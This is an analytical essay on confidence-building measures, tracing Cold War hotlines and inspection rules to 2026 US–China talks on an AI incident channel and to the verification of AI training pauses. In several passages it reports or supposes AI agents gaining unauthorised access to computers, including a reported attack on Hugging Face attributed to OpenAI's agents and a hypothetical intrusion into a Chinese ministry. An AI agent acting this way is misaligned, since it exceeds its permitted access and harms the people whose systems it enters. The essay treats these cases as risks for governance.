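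A hotline can correct a mistaken belief about a particular event. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why. Without that message, Soviet officers who saw American warplanes heading for Egypt might have thought the United States was joining the war.

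Leaders can also use the hotline to threaten or lie. Two days after the attack on the Liberty, Kosygin warned Johnson that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria. In December 1979, President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly called false. Carter had understood Soviet actions correctly, so there was no misperception to correct.

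### Rules for ships that meet at sea

American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer Walker twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A captain in that position had a few minutes to decide whether the other ship was careless, showing off or about to attack.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required the US and Soviet navies to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their manoeuvres and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at each other. It did not require either navy to give up ships or weapons. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

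Fewer dangerous manoeuvres gave captains fewer chances to misread one. The rules also made the remaining manoeuvres more informative. An aimed gun is poor evidence of an attack when crews regularly aim at passing ships, but it is stronger evidence once both navies forbid the practice.

The agreement was tested early, in October 1973, when about 150 American and Soviet naval ships crowded into the Mediterranean during another Arab–Israeli war. Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American aircraft carriers, but the fleets avoided serious collisions. The agreement could not prevent a collision that one side wanted. In February 1988, two American warships entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Soviet ships warned by radio that they would collide with the American ships and then did, though neither side had misunderstood the other.

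### Announcing and inspecting exercises

An army preparing to invade looks much like an army on exercise. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states were expected to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, but other states had no right to check. In September 1981, while Poland was in crisis, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise nearby, Zapad-81, without giving the number of troops.

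The Stockholm Document, which 35 states adopted in September 1986, was much stricter. A state had to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers if it involved 17,000 or more troops. Any of the other states could demand an inspection at short notice, and the host had to accept up to three a year. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

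These rules corrected the belief that an ordinary exercise was cover for an attack. As with the guns at sea, they also made a breach more alarming, because a peaceful state now had little reason to assemble a large force without notice. One rule did restrict what armies could do, by barring exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless states had announced them well over a year ahead.

### Whether the measures or the politics did the work

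Relations were already improving when the two superpowers agreed to these measures. The hotline agreement came a few weeks before a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first agreements on strategic arms at the same summit that produced the Incidents at Sea Agreement. At the Stockholm talks, the Soviet Union accepted inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev decided to seek arms reductions. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, travelled there to announce the change.

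This makes it hard to say what the measures achieved. Suppose that dangerous encounters fall from 100 a year to 40 after an agreement. If better relations would have reduced them to 60 anyway, the agreement explains only a third of the fall. For similar reasons, Marie-France Desjardins warned against overselling CBMs in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996).

One way around the problem is to look at what happened when relations got worse. The naval agreement survived the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner in 1983, and officers from both navies continued to meet in the early 1980s. This suggests that the agreement had some value of its own, at least to the navies. The Stockholm negotiations opened in January 1984, when relations were very bad, but made little progress until Gorbachev came to power. Hostile governments may therefore find it easier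 to maintain a useful measure than to create one.

The Cold War record suggests that confidence-building measures can help forces that want to avoid a clash, but there is little sign that they changed what either superpower wanted. The Soviet nuclear stockpile more than doubled between the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 1986 Stockholm Document.

### Calls that China did not answer

The American experience with China has been less encouraging. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls for hours. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and later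 said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

Such a refusal can have causes other than the hostility an American official might see in it. Chinese officers have little authority to discuss a crisis until the party leadership has settled on a position. Beijing also suspends military contacts to show displeasure, as it did in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. American officials report that their Chinese counterparts compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. If Beijing holds that view, it may leave a call unanswered to make American forces more careful.

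Military leaders do sometimes reach their counterparts by phone. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called General Li Zuocheng to say that none was coming, as he later told the Senate. If the intelligence was right, Chinese leaders held the kind of specific false belief that a call can correct.

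An unanswered call might do more harm in an AI incident than it did in 2001 or 2023. An aircraft collision is over in seconds, but an AI agent can keep breaking into computers while officials decide whether to answer.

### Proposals for AI

Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney considered what confidence-building measures could do for military AI in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea in a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security. Their proposals included an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches.

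An agreement of this kind would be harder to write for autonomous vessels. As CNAS explains, a human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous vessel will follow its programming even when the situation has changed. The 1972 rules could leave a lot to good seamanship, but rules for autonomous vessels would have to be precise enough for engineers to program. Each navy would also need some idea of how the other's vessels behave, which is information navies prefer to keep secret.

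Horowitz and Scharre also wanted armed forces to be more open about how they test AI. If one side is cutting its tests short for fear of falling behind, evidence that its rival is testing properly could ease that fear without revealing much about what the rival's systems can do.

At a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, participants considered confidence-building measures for more than armed forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* proposes crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, and publishing "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks. It also proposes marking AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin, which might stop a government from mistaking a forged video for a rival's real order. Participants suggested that rivals could work together to find weaknesses in each other's models by attacking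 them, rehearse crises in tabletop exercises, and share data and tests.

Companies could carry out many of these measures without a treaty. The workshop's participants thought voluntary measures suited a technology that changes quickly, because states can start small and revise them. But they also cited Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney's point that states can discard such measures just as easily.

The proceedings partly address governments' fear of giving away secrets. Research into making models safe is largely separate from research into making them more powerful, so rivals can share tests for dangerous behaviour while keeping their training methods private. The separation is incomplete, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon also reveals how much the model knows about biology. In the formal models, such disclosures can make close rivals hurry. The workshop also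 had a narrow membership. None of the named organisations is Chinese, though some participants remained anonymous.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to September 2026

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments issued separate statements and did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

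In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either government, because neither was known to be planning anything else and neither offered a way to check. Still, it publicly committed both leaders to the same position.

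Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the subject in the spring of 2026, when officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The May summit provided for new trade and investment bodies, according to the Greek news site InfoCom, but the AI channel took longer. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not cover export controls on chips. Leaving them out probably made an agreement easier to reach, but they were the subject on which China most wanted concessions.

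Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Both are economic officials. That makes sense for a dispute about chips, but less for an intrusion into a power grid, which would first concern intelligence agencies and the military.

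Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains that the two governments described this in similar terms but used different names. The White House referred to "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on the term, while the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the China–US AI Dialogue. The difference could matter if the governments ever have to decide which incidents to report, because a simple AI program that crashes a hospital's computers is not superintelligence.

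The September announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. Someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations blamed a lack of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article predicted that the November talks would consider how to grade AI risks, how quickly to report an incident, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. The last item would go beyond a normal CBM, which is voluntary.

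In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the American consultant Paul Triolo argued that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to run the system. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. With Chan's threshold, the first real message could come during a disaster, whereas Triolo's might lead officials to exchange messages often enough to get used to each other.

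### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent announced the main result for AI in a television interview the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military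 understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The 2026 promise rested only on an American official's word, whereas both governments had put a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in writing in 2024.

Bessent may have described a private conversation accurately. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, and China might have left out the details because it did not want to discuss its weapons. But Bessent's wording is ambiguous, because "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". An American commander and a Chinese one could each follow the version that suited them and accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

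Trump went further than Bessent on regulation. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate rules for safety. *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reports that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips and that the White House had not yet released its own.

The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the promised round of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News dated the next round to 27 November and said teams had been preparing the agenda online and in person. There is no confirmation that the meeting took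 place.

Relations over technology had meanwhile worsened. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that on 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of creating a "technological iron curtain" with its export controls. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the dialogue continues through this dispute, as the naval meetings did in the early 1980s, that will be better evidence of its value than the friendly welcome in Shenzhen.

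### Whether CBMs can affect deliberate racing

The main objection to confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI is that they have no effect on deliberate racing. A government that means to stay ahead whatever its rival does will not slow down because the rival has explained itself. The Cold War supports the objection, since the hotline did not prevent the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and no CBM stopped the growth of nuclear arsenals.

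Notification and inspection can nevertheless expose a deliberate racer. Russia inherited the rules on military exercises, which European states strengthened after the Cold War in a series of agreements called the Vienna Document. In February 2022 Ukraine used them to ask Russia to explain the troops near its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. Its silence was an imperfect warning, because Russia had also refused to explain a build-up in April 2021 and had not invaded then. The rules did not prevent the war, but they gave Ukraine and its allies more evidence, which is useful only to governments willing to act on it.

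An equivalent rule for AI would require each country to announce its largest training runs. A secret run would then be more incriminating than it is today, when no announcement is required. But Ukraine knew what to ask about because Russia's tanks were visible to satellites, whereas a government can't demand an explanation for a training run it doesn't know about.

A deliberate racer can also use the rules to hide what it is doing, and false declarations do more harm than silence if they persuade a rival to stop looking. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories, and the Soviet Union took part while its Biopreparat program continued to develop weapons. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that an exercise would involve 12,700 troops, just below the 13,000 at which they would have had to invite observers. Many Western officials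 thought the true number was far higher.

CBMs may have more effect on how a race begins. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a government holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose Beijing is 75 per cent sure of American restraint when an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese ministry. If Beijing thinks such an intrusion is twice as likely when the United States is racing, its confidence falls to 60 per cent and it starts racing. If a prompt explanation convinced Beijing that the intrusion was an accident with no bearing on American plans, its confidence would return to 75 per cent and it would continue to hold back.

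This benefit disappears if the United States is already racing for its own reasons, because Beijing would then be right to stop trusting it. Reducing false alarms could still matter in a country whose leaders disagree, because it would weaken the officials who use those alarms to argue for a faster race, even if the president has already decided.

CBMs can also build institutions that a later agreement would need. Inspectors gained experience visiting military exercises under the Stockholm Document just before the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed far more intrusive inspections. The American and Soviet governments had also agreed that September to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which later handled notifications under arms treaties. Gorbachev's change of policy probably explains most of this progress. But an American president and a Chinese leader who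 suddenly wanted to limit AI could act faster if their staffs already agreed on what counts as a dangerous model and how to test for one.

The opposite worry is that leaders will treat a hotline as a substitute for limits. A summit that produces a channel lets both leaders claim success without giving anything up, but this does harm only if they could otherwise have agreed on more. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thought that the September summit might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow, according to VOA. If they are right, the channel has not yet taken the place of a better agreement. It might do so later, if an accident made both publics demand limits and their governments cited the hotline as a reason not to agree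 to any.

Leaks are a more immediate problem. A government that reports an accident may reveal how its companies' agents get into protected computers, and the victim may have to reveal which of its systems were weak. Triolo thought that whether the channel lasts would depend on how it protects such information. A government that is racing deliberately would welcome these reports from others but delay sending its own.

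### The measures of 2026

The table sets out what the two governments have agreed or discussed, and what each measure could achieve if it worked.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Misreading it could correct | Restricts a capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, with no public starting date | That a runaway AI agent is a state attack | No |
| AI dialogue | One round in September; November round unconfirmed | That the rival does not take shared dangers seriously | No |
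| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by the United States | That the rival is releasing models without proper tests | No |
| Shared risk grades and reporting rules | On the Chinese agenda for November | That an unreported minor incident was a cover-up | No |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Announced by Bessent, but in no written statement | That the rival will let machines start a war | Only how armed forces use AI |

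The incident channel is the most useful of these measures, but its value depends on speed. Suppose Chinese investigators would consider an American intrusion equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Washington reports it before they find it, they have good reason to think it was an accident, because an attacker would rarely give itself away. If 70 per cent of innocent governments and 10 per cent of guilty ones would report so early, the probability of an accident rises from 50 to 88 per cent. An explanation given only after they find the intrusion is very weak evidence. If 95 per cent of innocent governments and 90 per cent of guilty ones would offer one, the probability rises only to 51 per cent.

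A deadline for reporting would therefore do more than a promise to communicate. But the American government can report only what it knows, and OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents as the probable source of the Hugging Face attack. This is why Triolo's advice to make companies report to their own governments matters. Without such a rule, the two governments could have an excellent telephone line but not learn of an incident until after it had done damage.

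The dialogue could help each side learn whether the other takes the dangers of AI seriously. In Sullivan's view, Chinese leaders found American warnings about loss of control abstract. If they saw the evidence and came to share those fears, both governments might see more danger in racing. In the game models, seeing more danger can restrain even a deliberate racer, so this may be a CBM's best chance of influencing one.

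Exchanging testing practices could supply some of that evidence. Bessent said before Shenzhen that the United States expected to share "best practices" for evaluating advanced models before their release. Such an exchange would show whether Chinese laboratories know how to look for dangerous behaviour, but not whether they do so or what they find. Sharing test results would be more reassuring but, for the reasons given earlier, also riskier between close competitors.

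The channel cannot work well without shared risk grades. If Washington considers an intrusion minor and does not report it, while Beijing considers it major, Beijing may conclude that the Americans tried to hide it. Agreed grades would make silence easier to interpret, but they would also show a dishonest government what it could do without having to report it, much as the limit of 13,000 troops may have done for Russia.

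Only the understanding on military decisions would restrict anything, and it would limit how armed forces use AI without stopping them from building it. The United States has continued to build it. On 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. Neither plan necessarily breaks the understanding, but both make it harder to keep, because waiting for a human to think slows down a system designed for speed.

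The existing limits on capability are unilateral. According to Gulf News, the American chip rule of November 2026 has reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models, and Beijing has proposed its own export controls on AI tools that can hack. Neither government offered these steps to reassure the other, and they are unlikely to do so.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. Monitoring would be very difficult. An officer who approved a machine's list of targets in a few seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording, and a foreign observer who saw the missiles launch could not tell whether the officer had read the list.

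## Whether declared restraint could hide AI preparation

If a government promised to slow its AI development, rivals could only partly check whether it was doing so. Neither the United States nor China has made such a promise, but OpenAI and Anthropic announced limited pauses in 2026, and several researchers have drafted agreements under which both countries would stop training more powerful models. A government could use such an agreement to hide continued development, as the Soviet Union used the Biological Weapons Convention to hide its weapons program. It could also keep its promise while preparing to resume training, as weapons laboratories prepared to resume testing during the nuclear test moratorium.

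### What can improve during a pause

A country that stopped training more powerful models could still install chips, build power stations, collect data, hire engineers and design better algorithms. An agreement that covered only training would allow these steps, even though they would shorten the country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to reach a forbidden capability once it decided to.

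In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how quickly this could happen. In the model, one country is six months behind another in AI. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. After both had paused for a year, a follower that secretly resumed would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7 months. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

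These figures come from an illustrative scenario. Even if the follower caught up, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first once its scheduled pause ended. The shrinking breakout time matters if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because the country holding it could use it to attack.

A pause can also speed up later development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a laboratory that pauses resumes with more computing power than it had before, and passes later milestones faster than if it had never stopped. The researcher Tom Davidson calls computing power that an agreement holds back "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. He was criticising *Plan A*, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China develop AI at an agreed pace under mutual inspection. The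 group has suggested further work on a version that would mainly limit computing power instead of algorithms, which might also be easier to enforce.

Algorithmic research is the hardest kind of preparation to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Researchers need many more chips to test whether an idea still works in a large model, so the later stages of their work are easier to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, which is few enough to monitor. Monitoring them will help less as AI does more of the research, because a copied program is harder to find than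 a person.

As with the test moratorium, preparation alone reveals little about intentions, but some kinds are more suspicious than others. Chips used to answer customers' questions have an obvious purpose, while a large idle cluster with training data already loaded is useful mainly for resuming training. An agreement could reduce this suspicion by requiring both sides to disconnect chips they are not using.

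### How long a breakout would take

Suppose a government wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which a 2025 California law counts a model as a frontier model. Each of its chips can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the peak speed of an H100, but achieves only 40 per cent of this because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. A site with 100,000 chips would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finish in about 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days.

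*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other equipment could bring the total to about 150 MW, or 15 MW for the smaller site. If algorithms become three times as efficient, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the FLOP.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Time for the run | Time with algorithms three times as efficient |
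|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 29 days | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 290 days | 96 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 8 years | 2.6 years |

These are minimum times, because they assume the chips are already in place, the data are ready and nothing breaks. They also leave out the later training that turns a raw model into a useful one. A government that still had to gather the chips in secret would need much longer.

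A government that wants to cheat therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. In an open race, the site with 10,000 chips would hardly be worth building, because rivals would release better models before it finished a training run. During a pause, the best permitted models stay the same, so a run that takes most of a year could still put the cheating government ahead.

A slower run also gives inspectors more time to find it. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering the large site and a 3 per cent chance of discovering the small one. They would catch the large site before it finished about 19 per cent of the time, and the small one about 25 per cent of the time. The cheat would therefore be safer at the large site, if it could build that site unnoticed. But if better algorithms cut the small site's run to 96 days, the chance of catching it would fall to 9 per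 cent. Secret progress in algorithms can therefore undo much of the protection that a limit on chips provides.

### Finding hidden chips

To enforce a limit on chips, inspectors have to ensure that known sites obey the rules, that new chips go only to known sites, and that nobody has hidden any old ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider the search for hidden chips the most likely of these tasks to fail. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the most advanced ones, and ASML is the only company that builds a machine essential for making them.

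Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them, but the data centres it had located held only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search of ownership would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

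The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it expects that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and estimates that a country using the other 1.5 per cent in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That remainder could still train a powerful model. By Epoch's count, 1.5 per cent of the world's chips is about 300,000. If one government had them all in one place, and they were as fast as those in the example above, they could complete the 10^26 FLOP run in under ten days. But the government would have to hide a site drawing about 450 MW. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project describes its model of covert projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty.

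Satellites can identify a large data centre from its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program using this method recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. On this evidence, a site with 10,000 chips is close to the smallest the method can detect, but only four sites in the sample were below 10 MW, so the exact limit is uncertain. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods. Electricity records can also help, because AI chips draw a steady load day and night, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines do too.

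Deliberate concealment makes all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although the largest such sites would be difficult to hide. Researchers are only beginning to study specific hiding places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites, which nobody had seriously investigated, and calls it unclear whether they could be built at the scale frontier training requires.

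An observer who finds a data centre may still not know what it is for. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. Epoch was describing the United States, where companies publish a lot of information and researchers can read building permits.

### Checking the chips that everyone knows about

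*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts and proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Some layers rely on equipment and others on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | A government may not trust chips that its rival could have altered |
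| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the site's activity with its declared work | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistle-blowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | A small, loyal staff may say nothing |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
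| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Suppose a company declares that it used a data centre to train a small, permitted model. Inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen part of the training on a computer that both sides trust and check whether they get the same result. Power meters would help them estimate how much computing the site had done in total. If the declared work accounted for only half of that computing, the company would have to explain the rest.

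Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance, and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, all six would miss the same violation less than 2 per cent of the time. But their failures would not be fully independent, because whistle-blowers, interviews and human spies all depend on what staff are willing to reveal. A government that chose its staff carefully might defeat all three.

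Larger projects are harder to keep secret. If each employee has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing a project in a given year, one with 500 employees has a 92 per cent chance of being exposed that year, and one with 50 has a 22 per cent chance. Rewards could make exposure more likely. Scher suggests copying an American financial regulator that gives whistle-blowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistle-blowers and their families. Fear can keep employees silent, which may be why the huge Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for so long.

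The layers that rely on people could be ready soon, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. That estimate covers only getting the equipment ready, and a government would also want time for its own experts to try to defeat it.

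Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states request an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. Scher points out that no state has ever used this right. An AI agreement with the same rule might therefore protect less in practice than on paper, unless the two governments made such visits routine from the start.

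### What a passed inspection is worth

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is keeping to a pause. It sends inspectors whose methods catch 70 per cent of cheats and wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest governments. An honest government passes 95 per cent of the time and a cheat 30 per cent, so a pass would raise Washington's estimate to 76 per cent. That is above the two-thirds threshold in the trust dilemma described earlier, so a single pass would change Washington's decision.

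If Washington's trust had started at 20 per cent, the same result would raise it only to 44 per cent. A second inspection of the same quality would raise it to 71 per cent, but only if it could catch what the first had missed, and a second visit to the same declared sites would not reveal a hidden one.

A failed inspection can also mislead. If Washington was 95 per cent sure that Beijing was honest before an inspection, the chance that Beijing was honest would still be 58 per cent after it failed, because honest governments would far outnumber cheats. Washington should then investigate further before it resumes training, though a shrinking breakout time would limit how long it could do so.

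Inspections can deter cheating even if they usually miss it. In Gan's main example, a pause that both countries keep is worth 2.5 to each. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the rival discovers it in time and starts developing AI again. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than keeping the pause. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. This level of monitoring would restrain a government that calculated as Gan assumes, but would offer little protection against one that valued a lead more highly.

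Monitoring also becomes more expensive as the pause continues, because inspectors have less time to achieve the same chance of discovery. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the pause impossible from the start. The limit rises to about 26 months if the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader. These figures depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are a poor guide to how long a real agreement would last.

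### Why governments refuse checks

An honest government may also want to keep inspectors out because, as Coe and Vaynman argued, proving compliance can make it less secure. An inspector who looked closely enough to rule out forbidden training might learn what a military model was for, or how a company had made its algorithms so efficient. A rival could also use a complete list of data centres to choose which buildings to sabotage. Gan's model accounts only for the resources that monitoring uses, not for this loss of security, so it probably makes agreements look easier to reach than they are.

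Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and relatively few uses, which makes it easier to inspect without disturbing the rest of the economy. Military and civilian AI often work in the same way and share the same infrastructure. Inspectors would have to look deeply into both to tell them apart, which would expose commercial and military secrets.

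Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI recognisable instead of controlling AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that required military systems to have distinctive hardware, watermarks or safety features. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since governments might pay more for approved products and keep unapproved ones out of their markets. The plan could help observers distinguish a commercial build-up from a military one, but it would do little about a general-purpose model that its owner could later adapt for war.

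Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about the most dangerous case, a project to build superintelligence. They argue that such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy, and that verification has succeeded under these conditions before. This seems right for a separate government project with its own enormous data centre. Their argument is less convincing if superintelligence grows out of the models that companies already sell, because inspectors would find the dangerous research mixed with ordinary commercial work.

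Engineers have proposed ways to verify an agreement without exposing so many secrets. In some of Baker and colleagues' designs, secure computers that both sides have examined would analyse data from network taps or repeat parts of a training run. Inspectors would learn whether the declared work matched the evidence, but would not see the model, its code or its data. Each side would still need to be sure the other had not tampered with the equipment to steal information or fake a result. Many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

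Better privacy would also make a refusal more revealing, because governments would have fewer innocent reasons to refuse. In the earlier example of foreign engineers monitoring data centres, a refusal lowered Washington's confidence that Beijing was a security seeker only to 31 per cent, because many security seekers also refused. If better privacy persuaded 90 per cent of security seekers to accept, a refusal would lower that confidence to 10 per cent.

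This gives governments a reason to pay for research on verification before they want an agreement. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this research could lower both the cost of checks and the security concerns that lead states to refuse them. They are less optimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, because those rules face severe political obstacles. An agreement about large training runs therefore looks more practical than one about drones, although armed forces may consider drones more urgent.

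### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026 for safety reasons, and neither presented its pause as an offer to China. Their announcements show how much a declaration of restraint can leave open. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The two-week pause covered the training that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks.

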